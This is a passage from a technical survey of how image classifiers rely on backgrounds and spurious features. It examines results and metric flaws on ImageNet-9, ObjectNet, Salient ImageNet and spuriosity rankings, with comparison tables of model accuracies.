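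Both networks have a much smaller gap when trained on ImageNet than when trained on IN-9L, and Xiao and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-trained models depend less on backgrounds. But the two ResNet-50s are almost equally accurate on Mixed-Rand, at 76.3% for the ImageNet model and 75.6% for the IN-9L model. Of the 8.3-point difference between their gaps, 7.6 points come from the ImageNet model's *lower* accuracy on Mixed-Same. The ImageNet-trained Wide-ResNet is 5 points less accurate on Mixed-Rand than its IN-9L counterpart, despite its smaller gap.

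The researchers tested two explanations for the smaller gaps. The first was that ImageNet's finer classes force a model to rely on the object, but training on 144 classes instead of nine, with the same images, reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. The second was the amount of data, but varying it 16-fold made no noticeable difference, and they left the question open.

The scoring method may be part of the answer. An ImageNet model chooses among 1,000 classes, of which 630 lie outside the nine and some, like "seashore", describe scenery. If only answers within the nine classes are accepted, a model that answers "seashore" for a dog pasted onto a beach is marked wrong, whichever class the beach came from. This could lower Mixed-Same accuracy and shrink the gap. It could also explain why ImageNet models scored only 12% to 21% on Only-BG-T, while models trained on IN-9L scored 42% to 46%.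 The scoring method in You instead adds up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes within each of the nine, so an outside class can't be the final answer.

A gap near zero does not guarantee good accuracy either. A ResNet-50 trained on Mixed-Rand, where backgrounds are unrelated to the class, had a gap of −0.2 points and scored 71.5% on Mixed-Rand, well above the 53.6% of the model trained on Original. But the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L scored 75.6% despite a gap of 14.3 points, so more training data improved accuracy on random backgrounds more than removing the correlation did. A model trained on Mixed-Next had a gap of −4.8 points because it relied on backgrounds but had learned to pair each class with the next one's, so backgrounds from the correct class misled it.

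### Whether more accurate models depend less on backgrounds

The abstract of the ImageNet-9 paper states that more accurate models tend to depend on backgrounds less. The body of the paper qualifies this, reporting that as ImageNet accuracy rises, models get better at classifying backgrounds alone but also lose less accuracy when the background is misleading. On this account, better models extract more information from the background but are also better at ignoring it when it conflicts with the foreground.

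In the table above, the rank correlation between accuracy and the gap is −0.7 for the ImageNet models (using ImageNet accuracy) and −0.9 for the IN-9L models (using accuracy on Original). Each correlation covers only five models, and the weakest ones contribute much of the trend. Among the three best ImageNet models, ResNet-50 has the lowest ImageNet accuracy but the smallest gap.

Li provides better evidence from a different test. Li used half of a pool of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest assignment of backgrounds to objects, then tested the other half. On new photographs, their average accuracy fell from 50.3% with random assignments to 43.7% with the hardest one. Less accurate classifiers had larger drops. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the size of the drop was −0.91 on the first set of photographs and −0.80 on the second. Classifiers trained on more than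 the standard ImageNet data also had smaller drops, so the extra data may explain part of the correlation.

This study also helps with the worry about cut-outs and strange scenes. Li pasted each object back onto its own background and excluded classifiers whose accuracy changed by more than one percentage point. Two of the 20 test classifiers failed this check on the first set and six on the second, even though the outlines came from the object masks in the COCO dataset rather than an automatic method like GrabCut. Blurring or trimming the edges barely changed the drop. The hardest combination was an airplane on a building, but 37% of COCO's airplane pictures contain a building, so an implausible pairing alone probably doesn't explain that result, although a building that fills the whole background is still unusual.

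### Recent scores

The accuracy claim looks weaker among strong recent models. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) compared several networks with their own method, iFAM. Its first stage selects the parts of the image that belong to the object, and its second stage receives only those parts. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three ways of training the same vision transformer on images and text, with a simple classifier fitted to the fixed features.

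| Source | Model | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aniraj and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 97.3 | 92.1 | 87.4 | 4.7 |
| Aniraj and colleagues | DINOv2, base size | 98.1 | 93.1 | 87.1 | 6.0 |
| Aniraj and colleagues | DINOv2, large size | 98.3 | 95.5 | 90.2 | 5.3 |
| Aniraj and colleagues | iFAM | 97.5 | 93.5 | 91.1 | 2.4 |
| *LeVLJEPA* | InfoNCE | 96.0 | 89.4 | 77.3 | 12.1 |
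| *LeVLJEPA* | SigLIP | 96.4 | 89.4 | 78.4 | 11.1 |
| *LeVLJEPA* | LeVLJEPA | 97.0 | 91.0 | 79.8 | 11.3 |

The large DINOv2 beats ResNet-152 on all three sets of images but has a larger gap. This pair contradicts the claim if "depending less" means having a smaller gap, but supports it if the phrase means being right more often when the background is random. The same ambiguity affects the new training method in *LeVLJEPA*. It has the highest accuracy in every column and the smallest fall from Original to Mixed-Rand, but SigLIP's background gap is 0.2 points smaller, a difference too small to mean much on a test of this size.

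High accuracy also creates a ceiling effect. All seven models score at least 96% on Original, so that set hardly separates them. A model with 90.2% on Mixed-Rand can't have a gap above 9.8 points, however heavily it relies on backgrounds for difficult pictures. The large DINOv2 has a smaller gap than the 2020 ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, but a larger relative increase in errors. Going from same-class to random backgrounds raised the ResNet-50's error rate by a third, from 17.7% to 23.7%, and more than doubled DINOv2's, from 4.5% to 9.8%.

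Models can still improve on Mixed-Rand, and iFAM shows that a model can reduce its background gap without losing much accuracy. iFAM's remaining gap of 2.4 points may be partly due to its first stage, which still uses the whole image to identify the object.

Piekarek and Szyc (2025), in *ImageNet-BG*, present a newer set of composites that addresses some of the older benchmark's faults. They took cut-outs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object masks, placed them on real scenes, textures and plain or noisy backgrounds, and had people rate the quality of the images.

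Recent papers use the name ImageNet-9 for different tests, so their scores can't be compared without checking what each one measured. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports accuracy on Mixed-Rand, which without Mixed-Same does not separate the effect of the background from the effect of pasting. *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) describes ImageNet-9 as a dataset in which classes correlate with texture, and reports ordinary accuracy on its unaltered images. Its "accuracy gap" is the difference between that figure and accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that models often misclassify. The 53.0-point gap for one version of its method therefore does not measure the effect of swapping backgrounds.

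## ObjectNet: new photographs with background, rotation and viewpoint controlled

ObjectNet consists of new photographs, so it avoids the pasting that complicates results on Waterbirds and ImageNet-9. Barbu and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to photograph objects in their homes. They chose the room, the object's rotation and the camera angle at random.

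### How workers took the photographs

Each worker saw a list of ten kinds of object and picked one that was in the house. Kinds with few photographs so far came up more often, which kept the classes similar in size. The instructions described the object in a few words but almost never showed a picture, because workers might then have looked for an item like the one in the picture. They also set three random conditions:

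- a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom)
- one of 50 rotations of the object
- one of three camera positions (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees)

An animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, showed workers how to turn the object. They then lined the object up with the same box on their phone's screen, with an accuracy of about 20 degrees.

The researchers received 95,824 images from 5,982 workers and threw out about 48% of them. Some workers had photographed a picture on a screen (23%), some worked from shared premises where many people would use the same backgrounds (20%), and some had used the wrong room (10%). The finished set has 50,000 images, as many as ImageNet's test set, in 313 classes. ImageNet shares 113 of these classes, so researchers can test an ImageNet model on them without further training.

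ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids tuning a model's parameters on the images. Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, makes users accept this rule before downloading it. Every image has a red border one pixel wide, which testers remove before use. Anyone who posts an image online has to leave the border on, which should make it easier to spot ObjectNet images that end up in another dataset.

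### The fall in accuracy and the three controls

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet's pictures of those classes, whether they counted only the model's top prediction or its top five. Newer networks did better on both datasets, but the gap did not shrink. In a small pilot, seven people named the objects in ObjectNet pictures correctly about 95% of the time.

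The researchers used ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, to estimate the effect of each control. For backgrounds, they ranked the four rooms by the network's accuracy within each class, then averaged the accuracies at each rank across classes. Average accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher in the best rooms than in the worst. The same procedure gave a gap of about 20 points for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. When they kept only the conditions in which the network did well, its accuracy mostly returned to its ImageNet level. They concluded that the three controls account for much of the fall in accuracy.

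However, the sorting inflates these gaps. A class has about 160 images, or 40 per room. Even if the room made no difference and the network scored its overall accuracy of 29% everywhere, its score on 40 images would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the best of four such scores would beat the worst by about 15 points on average. Actual accuracy varied by class, from under 5% for plates to between 60% and 80% for plungers, which lowers the chance gap to perhaps 13 points. Chance could therefore produce most or all of the reported background gap. For the three viewpoints, the same calculation gives 9 or 10 points, which leaves more room for a real effect. Some rotations have only a few images per class, so chance differences are larger there.

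Keeping only the best conditions has the same problem, because it partly selects images that the network happened to get right. It would be better to sort the conditions using half of the images and measure the gap on the other half.

Even a reliable background gap wouldn't show that the *usual* room helps. If the network recognized plates best in bathrooms, the bathroom would count as the best room for plates.

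### Fine-tuning on ObjectNet

The researchers made one exception to their own rule and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet images. These are the resulting accuracies in percent:

| Training images per class | 113 shared classes | All 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | – |
| 8 | 39 | 23 |
| 16 | 45 | 28 |
| 64 | 50 | 31 |

Training on eight images per class raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 10 points, compared with an average of about 37 points across 11 other datasets in an earlier survey. Barbu and colleagues took the small gain as evidence that ObjectNet is hard because of its controls, rather than some peculiarity of its pictures that a model could learn from a few examples.

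The comparison is not quite fair, because models on the other datasets were still learning the classes, while ResNet-152 had already learned the 113 shared ones. The rise from 29% to 50% is also about half the size of the 40 to 45 point fall.

On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer on balanced images corrected most of a model's errors because the network already had good features for birds. ObjectNet's rooms are random, so retraining on its images should also teach the last layer to give less weight to misleading backgrounds, but the network still got half of the pictures wrong. This suggests that it lacked the features to recognize many of the objects as the workers had photographed them, although learning to separate 113 classes with 64 images of each is also much harder than separating two.

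### What else differs from ImageNet

ObjectNet breaks several correlations at once, so a low score does not measure reliance on backgrounds. Changing the room leaves the object as it was, but changing the rotation or viewpoint alters how the object looks. A chair on its side has a different outline, and a mug seen from above may show little more than a circle, so a model that ignored the background completely could still fail to recognize both.

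Vision models have trouble recognizing objects at odd angles when the background contains no cues. *Objaverse* (2022), which presents a large library of 3D objects, tests CLIP models on objects rendered from 12 random angles against a plain background. The models' accuracy on a typical image was far lower than the share of objects they recognized in at least one of the 12. Some of that difference comes from having 12 tries. But *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) separately found that CLIP models came close to their ImageNet accuracy on upright objects and did worse on objects in unusual poses.

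ObjectNet's pictures also come from ordinary phones, often in poor indoor light, while most ImageNet photographs are ones people chose to share online. All of ObjectNet's objects are household items that a person can move safely. Some correlations remain despite the controls. Pose still partly depends on the class, because workers had to hold some kinds of object in position and some objects are easier to rotate than others.

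Labels are another source of error. ObjectNet's classes come from a list of household objects, so researchers have to match them to ImageNet's classes, and if a match is loose, a reasonable answer can be scored as wrong.

### Showing models only the object

Barbu and colleagues describe many of their backgrounds as not particularly cluttered. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, disagreed, arguing that ImageNet pictures often show a single object close up while ObjectNet pictures tend to show several, so networks trained to name one object faced a different task. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and ran six networks on the contents of the boxes.

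Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points compared with the same networks on whole pictures. For bananas it went from 26.9% to 70.3%. The gain over the scores Barbu and colleagues published was only 10 to 15 points, because Borji's scores on whole pictures were lower than theirs. He did not have their code and may have prepared the images differently. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), the later version of his paper, gives the same two ranges. Borji estimated that even a 30-point gain on the published scores would leave accuracy on ObjectNet at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet.

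As with the wildlife pictures that Beery and colleagues cropped, the accuracy recovered by cropping reflects more than the removal of misleading backgrounds. Cropping the ObjectNet pictures also removed other objects that a model might have named correctly without getting credit. The 2020 paper has no matching test on cropped ImageNet pictures, where accuracy might also have risen. Borji also acknowledged that he hadn't measured whether ObjectNet is more cluttered than ImageNet.

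He didn't think models should ignore context altogether, since people use it too. While drawing the boxes, he also found wrong labels, objects partly hidden by the hand holding them, and packages he could identify only by reading their text. These problems lower a model's score but don't involve any correlation between object and background.

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, tested how much the framing of a picture matters. They gave a ResNet-50 each picture in 36 crops, at various positions and sizes, and counted the picture as correct if the network got any crop right. Accuracy on ObjectNet rose from 36.2% to 69.6%. This scoring is generous, since random guessing would reach 31.9%, but the same scoring gave 94.5% on ImageNet, so bad framing explains at most part of the gap. Zooming in on the centre also helped the ImageNet-trained networks. The researchers therefore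 warned that a model could improve on ObjectNet by learning to look at the middle of the picture, without getting better at recognizing unusual poses.

The closest thing to a reply from ObjectNet's creators is *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023). Mayo, Cummings and colleagues cropped 2,500 pictures from each dataset around the labelled object and showed them to people for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds. People found the two sets about equally hard. Models were still less accurate on the ObjectNet pictures, and the gap was wider for pictures that people needed more time to recognize.

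The researchers cropped both sets, so clutter can't fully explain the gap. It is also hard to argue that ObjectNet's objects are simply less recognizable. Cropping also removed most of the background, so pose, viewing angle and unusual examples of a class probably explain more of the remaining gap than the room does.

### Scores from 2019 to 2026

The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet and on the classes ObjectNet shares with it. The large zero-shot models come from *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced a CLIP-type model called PEcore. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced the successor to DINOv2, instead used fixed features with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet.

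| Model | Type of test | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Trained on ImageNet | 56.2 | 14.2 | Taesiri and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | Trained on ImageNet | 75.8 | 36.2 | Taesiri and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Zero-shot | 75.0 | 66.3 | Taesiri and colleagues |
| CoCa | Zero-shot | 86.3 | 82.7 | *Perception Encoder* |
| LiT-22B | Zero-shot | 85.9 | 87.6 | *Perception Encoder* |
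| SigLIP 2 | Zero-shot | 85.0 | 88.0 | *Perception Encoder* |
| PEcore G | Zero-shot | 85.4 | 88.2 | *Perception Encoder* |
| DINOv2 | Linear classifier | 87.3 | 66.4 | *DINOv3* |
| DINOv3 | Linear classifier | 88.4 | 79.0 | *DINOv3* |
| SigLIP 2 | Linear classifier | 89.1 | 78.6 | *DINOv3* |
| PEcore G | Linear classifier | 89.3 | 80.2 | *DINOv3* |

Small differences in accuracy between papers don't mean much. For example, Barbu and colleagues got 29% from ResNet-152, while Taesiri and colleagues got 36.2% from the smaller ResNet-50.

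The difference between ResNet-50 and CLIP is far too large for that to matter. They are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but CLIP is 30 points ahead on ObjectNet. In *Growing ObjectNet*, Mayo, Lu and colleagues (2022) credited CLIP and LiT with significant progress in closing the gap, but added that much of the dataset remained unsolved, particularly the classes that aren't in ImageNet.

PEcore's 88.2% appears to be the highest published score on the shared classes. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), for example, includes it among its tests of a new method for fine-tuning vision-language models.

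Three of the zero-shot models in the table are more accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The ImageNet score covers 1,000 classes and the ObjectNet score only 113, so this does not show that ObjectNet has become easier than ImageNet. The original drop of 40 to 45 points came from comparing the same 113 classes in both datasets.

### What the rise shows about spurious features

A model can score higher on ObjectNet without relying less on backgrounds. CLIP-type models train on hundreds of millions or billions of web images, which probably include more strange angles, odd-looking objects and casual snapshots than ImageNet does. The training data could also include some of ObjectNet's own images, which are public.

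Training on video also seems to help. Fine-tuning an early version of PEcore on 17 million captioned videos raised its ObjectNet accuracy from 85.8% to 87.5%, but its ImageNet accuracy only from 83.3% to 83.7%. ObjectNet accuracy may have risen more because a video often shows an object from several sides, although videos may also show objects in a wider range of places.

Tests of individual factors give little evidence that CLIP's lead comes from handling backgrounds better. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) uses ImageNet-X, a set of ImageNet pictures that people annotated with what is unusual about each one. For each factor, the paper compares a model's accuracy on the affected pictures with what its overall accuracy would predict. CLIP models did better than other models on six of the ten factors, including colour, shape, texture and small objects. They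 did about the same on background and worse on pose.

The evidence on pose is mixed. *SI-Score* (2021) reports that CLIP models handled rotated objects better than a ResNet-50 did. As for backgrounds, CLIP might even depend on them more than older networks do. Zooming in on the centre did not raise its accuracy in experiments by Taesiri and colleagues, who think CLIP works best when the picture includes enough background.

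Training on ImageNet seems to teach models something that fails on ObjectNet. With a linear classifier trained on ImageNet, PEcore is 3.9 points more accurate on ImageNet than it is zero-shot, but 8 points less accurate on ObjectNet. SigLIP 2 shows the same pattern, though the two papers used slightly different versions of the model. The classifier may have learned to rely on ImageNet's usual backgrounds, its usual poses, or the way its labels separate similar classes. Some of the difference could also come from how the two papers scored the answers.

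## Salient ImageNet: adding noise to core and spurious regions

Salient ImageNet adds noise to one part of an ordinary ImageNet photograph. If a model does not rely on a spurious region, such as the water around a duck, noise there should not change its prediction. The test needs a map of the core and spurious regions in each picture. Drawing hundreds of thousands of these maps by hand would be very expensive, so Singla and Feizi asked people to judge whether a few features per class were core or spurious, then used a neural network to locate those features in many more pictures.

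### How the dataset marks core and spurious features

The network is a ResNet-50 that went through adversarial training, which means training on images altered by small perturbations chosen to cause errors. Just before its class scores, it has a layer of 2,048 neurons. In networks trained this way, a single neuron often responds to something people can recognize, such as a bird's head or a stretch of water. The procedure has four steps:

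1. Pick the five most important neurons for each class. A neuron's importance is its average activation on the training images that the network assigns to the class, multiplied by the weight that connects it to the class's score.
2. Show workers on Mechanical Turk what each neuron responds to. They see the five images that activate it most, heatmaps of the areas responsible, and copies of the images altered to activate it even more. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy made it clear that the neuron responded to the wires.
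3. Ask five workers whether the neuron responds to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them choose the main object, the feature is core. If most choose one of the other two, it is spurious.
4. Take the 65 training images of the class that activate the neuron most, about 5% of the class. For each one, the neuron's activation map gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, and this map serves as the mask for the feature.

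Singla and Feizi did this for 232 classes, chosen mainly because models found them especially easy or especially hard. Workers judged 1,000 of the 1,160 class-neuron pairs to be core and the other 160 to be spurious. At least one feature was spurious in 93 classes, and all five were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". The dataset has 52,521 images.

Since workers had seen only five images per neuron, the researchers checked whether the labels held for all 65 images. For each spurious feature, new workers compared the five images with the highest activation and the five with the lowest. In 152 of 160 cases (95%), most workers said the heatmaps showed the same thing. This supports the heatmaps, but it doesn't test whether the first workers were right to call the feature spurious.

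### The noise test

For an image x and a mask m, the noisy image is

x + σ(z ⊙ m),

where z is random noise from a standard normal distribution, ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Pixels with a mask value near 1 get the full noise and pixels near 0 hardly change. Most of the experiments use σ = 0.25, which leaves the content of the picture recognizable.

An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labelled 95.4% of the clean images in the class "drake" (a male duck). Noise on any one spurious feature, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any one core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This criterion is lenient because it compares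 the largest drop from a spurious feature with the smallest drop from a core one.

To score a whole model, Singla and Feizi merged the masks in each image and defined two measures. Core accuracy is accuracy when noise is added to the spurious regions, so the model must rely mostly on core features. Spurious accuracy is accuracy when noise is added to the core regions. A model that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

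The Salient ImageNet paper tested ResNet-50, Wide-ResNet-50 and two sizes of EfficientNet, all convolutional networks. At every noise level, accuracy fell by similar amounts whether the noise was in the core or the spurious regions. The paper concludes that these models do not distinguish between the two, and calls this unsurprising because empirical risk minimization (ERM) gives a model no information about which regions matter.

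### Why the metric changed in 2022

Singla and colleagues extended the dataset to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The new version, Salient ImageNet-1M, has labels for 5,000 pairs of class and neuron, of which 630, from 357 classes, are spurious. The test set has 226,946 images and a separate training set has 1,054,221.

The paper also gives three reasons to distrust the original core and spurious accuracies:

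- They came from different images. Core accuracy used only pictures with a spurious mask and spurious accuracy only pictures with a core mask, so one might be lower just because its pictures were harder.
- The spurious masks were less reliable. In a new check on 260 images per feature, workers confirmed 96.48% of the core features but only 86.83% of the spurious ones.
- The masks could overlap. A mask meant for the background sometimes covered much of the object, so noise on the "spurious" region also damaged core features.

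The revised test uses only core masks. The original masks often missed parts of the object, so the test enlarges each one by up to 30 pixels in every direction, on images 224 pixels wide. Everything outside the enlarged mask now counts as the spurious region. Both accuracies are measured on the same images, and the two regions hardly overlap.

This solves the three problems but changes what the test measures. The region outside the mask includes empty sky and blank walls as well as the features workers identified as spurious, while the enlarged core region includes a strip of background. The test also requires at least one core feature per class, so it leaves out the 15 classes where all five features were spurious. Models may well rely on spurious features most in those classes.

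### Relative core sensitivity

A model that tolerates noise well will have a small gap between core and spurious accuracy, whatever it relies on. Relative core sensitivity (RCS) is meant to correct for this by dividing the gap by the largest one possible for a model with the same average accuracy under noise. If C is core accuracy, S is spurious accuracy and ā is their average, then

RCS = (C − S) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)).

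The denominator has this form because both accuracies must lie between 0 and 1. If the average is below one half, the gap is largest when S = 0 and C = 2ā. If it is above one half, the gap is largest when C = 1 and S = 2ā − 1, which makes the gap 2(1 − ā).

For example, Singla and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with ERM and measured a core accuracy of 52.02% and a spurious accuracy of 12.12%. The gap is 39.90 points and the average is 32.07%. The largest possible gap with that average is 64.14 points, so RCS is 39.90 / 64.14, or about 0.62. The paper gives 0.624, probably because it averages the scores of four training runs.

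When the average is above one half, as it is for most pretrained models, RCS depends only on the ratio of two error rates: errors with noise on the object and errors with noise elsewhere. These are the scores for three pretrained networks, with accuracies in percent:

| Network | Clean | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | Gap (points) | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2 | 84.5 | 57.6 | 26.9 | 0.46 |
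| Wide-ResNet-50 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 81.4 | 12.0 | 0.47 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.2 | 91.2 | 82.3 | 8.8 | 0.33 |

ResNet-50 has more than twice the gap of Wide-ResNet-50, but their RCS is almost the same because both make nearly three times as many errors with noise on the object as with noise elsewhere.

EfficientNet-B4 shows that the correction is incomplete. Noise outside the object raised its accuracy by 4 points, which suggests that it doesn't rely heavily on the background, yet it has the lowest RCS of the three models. Its RCS is low because noise on the object also did little damage.

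The same thing can happen to a model that never uses the background. Suppose two models both ignore the background and label 90% of clean images correctly, so each has a core accuracy of 90%. With noise on the object, one still gets 80% right and the other only 20%, which gives them RCS values of 0.33 and 0.78. A low RCS can therefore mean either that a model relies on spurious features or that it recognizes objects well through noise.

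This makes it risky to compare very different kinds of model by RCS. Singla and colleagues made two such comparisons, finding lower average RCS for vision transformers than for convolutional networks, and for adversarially trained ResNets than for ordinary ones.

The paper also uses the masks for training. Its best method adds noise outside the core mask to randomly chosen batches and penalizes the model when small changes there would affect its loss. Core accuracy rose from 52.02% to 63.86% and RCS from 0.624 to 0.759, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. But the models were trained on the same kind of noise used in the test, so part of the gain may come from tolerating noise better rather than relying less on the background. The penalty alone, which involves no noise, raised RCS only to 0.633, an increase well within the variation between training runs.

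### Whether models distinguish the two regions

In the 2022 results, all 42 pretrained models have higher core accuracy than spurious accuracy. ResNet-50 lost 34.6 points with noise on the object and 7.8 with noise elsewhere. These results seem to contradict the 2021 conclusion, which covered the three architectures in the table above.

The two results are probably compatible, because the tests average over different classes and image regions. The 2021 core accuracy is measured only on classes with a known spurious feature, with noise added to that feature. In the 2022 version, 643 of the 985 classes have no spurious feature among their five most important neurons, and much of the noise lands on areas that no model is likely to use. Noise on the object should therefore do more damage on average, even if the models still rely on water to recognize drakes. The overlapping masks probably also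 made the core and spurious regions look more alike in 2021 than they were.

The newer result is better evidence that models generally rely more on the object than on its surroundings. It doesn't show how much more, because RCS doesn't adjust for the size of the two regions, and noise over a larger area can reduce accuracy more. It also doesn't overturn the finding that in some classes a spurious feature matters more than a core one.

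### What the masks miss

All the features come from one network's five most important neurons per class. In the 2021 data, spurious features were more common at ranks four and five than at the top, so examining more neurons per class would probably reveal more of them. Using a different method, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) collected spurious features for 100 classes in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. Salient ImageNet lists no spurious features for 46 of those classes, including hummingbirds, which often appear beside bird feeders.

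Neuhaus and colleagues attribute this to the choice of neurons. The five neurons with the highest average contribution to a class often respond to very similar images, so a feature found in only some of the class's images is easy to miss. They instead looked for combinations of neurons that vary most within a class. One combination for "hummingbird" picked out the feeder, which is clearly visible in 15% of the training images.

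Some labels also had only a narrow majority. For the Alpine ibex, three of five workers labelled the mountains in the background spurious, while the other two thought that the neuron responded to the animal.

Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss cues such as a person's gender or race, which have no specific location in the picture for a heatmap to highlight. But the method can sometimes reveal such cues. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of neurons to study hair colour in CelebA and found some that responded to faces rather than hair. The images that activated these neurons most showed people of similar skin colour.

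Another problem is that the test images come from ImageNet's training set, so nearly every pretrained ImageNet model was trained on them. The pretrained ResNet-50 classified 92.2% of the clean images correctly and had an RCS of 0.46. The ResNet-50 that Singla and colleagues trained without these images classified 74.4% correctly and had a much higher RCS of 0.62. Memorization may explain only part of these differences, because the two networks also differed in other ways, such as how long they trained and how much their training images were altered, but the results clearly show that RCS isn't a fixed property of an architecture.

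### Noise as a distribution shift

Singla and Feizi chose noise because black patches would be unfamiliar to ImageNet models. But most of these models have not trained on images with noise in one region either, so accuracy may fall because of the noise itself rather than the loss of a feature.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed how large this effect can be with black patches in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. As they covered more of a picture, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", apparently because of the pattern of squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when they covered the least relevant parts first. They report similar conclusions for other ways of replacing pixels. Salient ImageNet's noise is milder because it leaves the original content visible, but the same objection applies to some degree.

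Vision transformers allow a cleaner test because a researcher can remove image patches entirely instead of painting over them. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, a vision transformer mostly kept its original prediction even without large parts of the image.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, compared patch removal with noise on 4,375 images from 20 Salient ImageNet classes. They removed one patch at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in the right class fell, then added noise inside and outside the core masks. They used each method to judge whether the area outside the object mattered more than the object in each image. The two methods agreed on 59.5% to 79.5% of the images, depending on the model and how the patches were combined. Two unrelated tests that each split the images evenly would agree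 on 50%, so the lower end of this range is weak support for the noise test. The disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and removing single patches also has a weakness, because a model can often make up for one missing patch with its neighbours.

### Spuriosity rankings: a check without noise

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, who created Salient ImageNet-1M, dropped the noise test in *Spuriosity Rankings*, which they wrote with Wang. They object that noise creates an artificial shift, that results depend too much on its strength, and that some models, especially vision transformers, have an advantage because they were trained with noise. Instead, they compare natural images that contain a spurious feature with others that don't.

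They use the same 630 spurious features to score each image. The score, called spuriosity, is

(1/k) · Σ (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / sᵢ,

where k is the number of spurious neurons for the class, rᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on image x, and μᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the class. For otters, pictures with rippling water score high and pictures of otters on land score low. The spurious gap is a model's accuracy on the ten highest-scoring validation images of each class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest. Validation images are not part of the training set, so this also avoids the problem of images the model has already seen.

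Wang and colleagues tested 89 models on the 357 classes with a spurious feature. All were 10 to 30 points less accurate when the feature was absent. This is good evidence that the features in Salient ImageNet affect models other than the one they were taken from, and that the noise test measured more than a reaction to noise.

The comparison has its own weakness because natural pictures differ in more than one way. An otter on land may also be smaller, further away or in an odd pose. These differences can also favor the low-scoring pictures. The paper notes that lighters are much easier to see in those than in the high-scoring ones, which show a flame in the dark.

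In 15.7% of the classes the gap was negative, meaning models did worse with the spurious feature present. The extreme case is "car wheel", where average accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the pictures where the spurious feature, the body of a car, was strongest. Many of these pictures show a whole car, and ImageNet also has classes for cars. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the highest-scoring images contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the lowest-scoring ones. So a model can lose accuracy by naming another object that is in the picture. A model's average gap combines these classes with ones like "otter", so it may hide some of the model's reliance on spurious features.

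The gaps for individual classes were similar from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. They also varied about three times as much between classes as between models. Wang and colleagues concluded that a model's training data influence its bias far more than its training method does. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because each class's gap rests on the same 20 images for every model. If the ten low-scoring pictures of a class happen to be hard for some unrelated reason, all 89 models will show a large gap for that class. Such accidents raise both the correlation between models and the variation between classes, but they mostly average out in comparisons of whole models across 357 classes.

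As on Waterbirds, retraining only the last layer removed much of the problem. Wang and colleagues retrained the last layers of five models on the 100 lowest-scoring training images of each class. This cut the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap.

### Spurious features that do harm

Neuhaus and colleagues object that a spurious feature is not always harmful. People also use context to become more confident in what they see, and a model that does the same may still recognize the object well. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it alone can make the model predict the class when the object is absent.

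Adding noise to the water tests whether a model still recognizes a drake when the water is degraded, but not whether it would label an empty pond "drake". A model may recognize a hummingbird without a feeder and still label every feeder "hummingbird". Ordinary test accuracy would probably not reveal this error, because ImageNet's test set has few pictures of feeders without hummingbirds.

Neuhaus and colleagues found 322 features in 233 classes that met their stricter criteria, and confirmed some of them with real photographs. Several ImageNet models labelled empty feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Some labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

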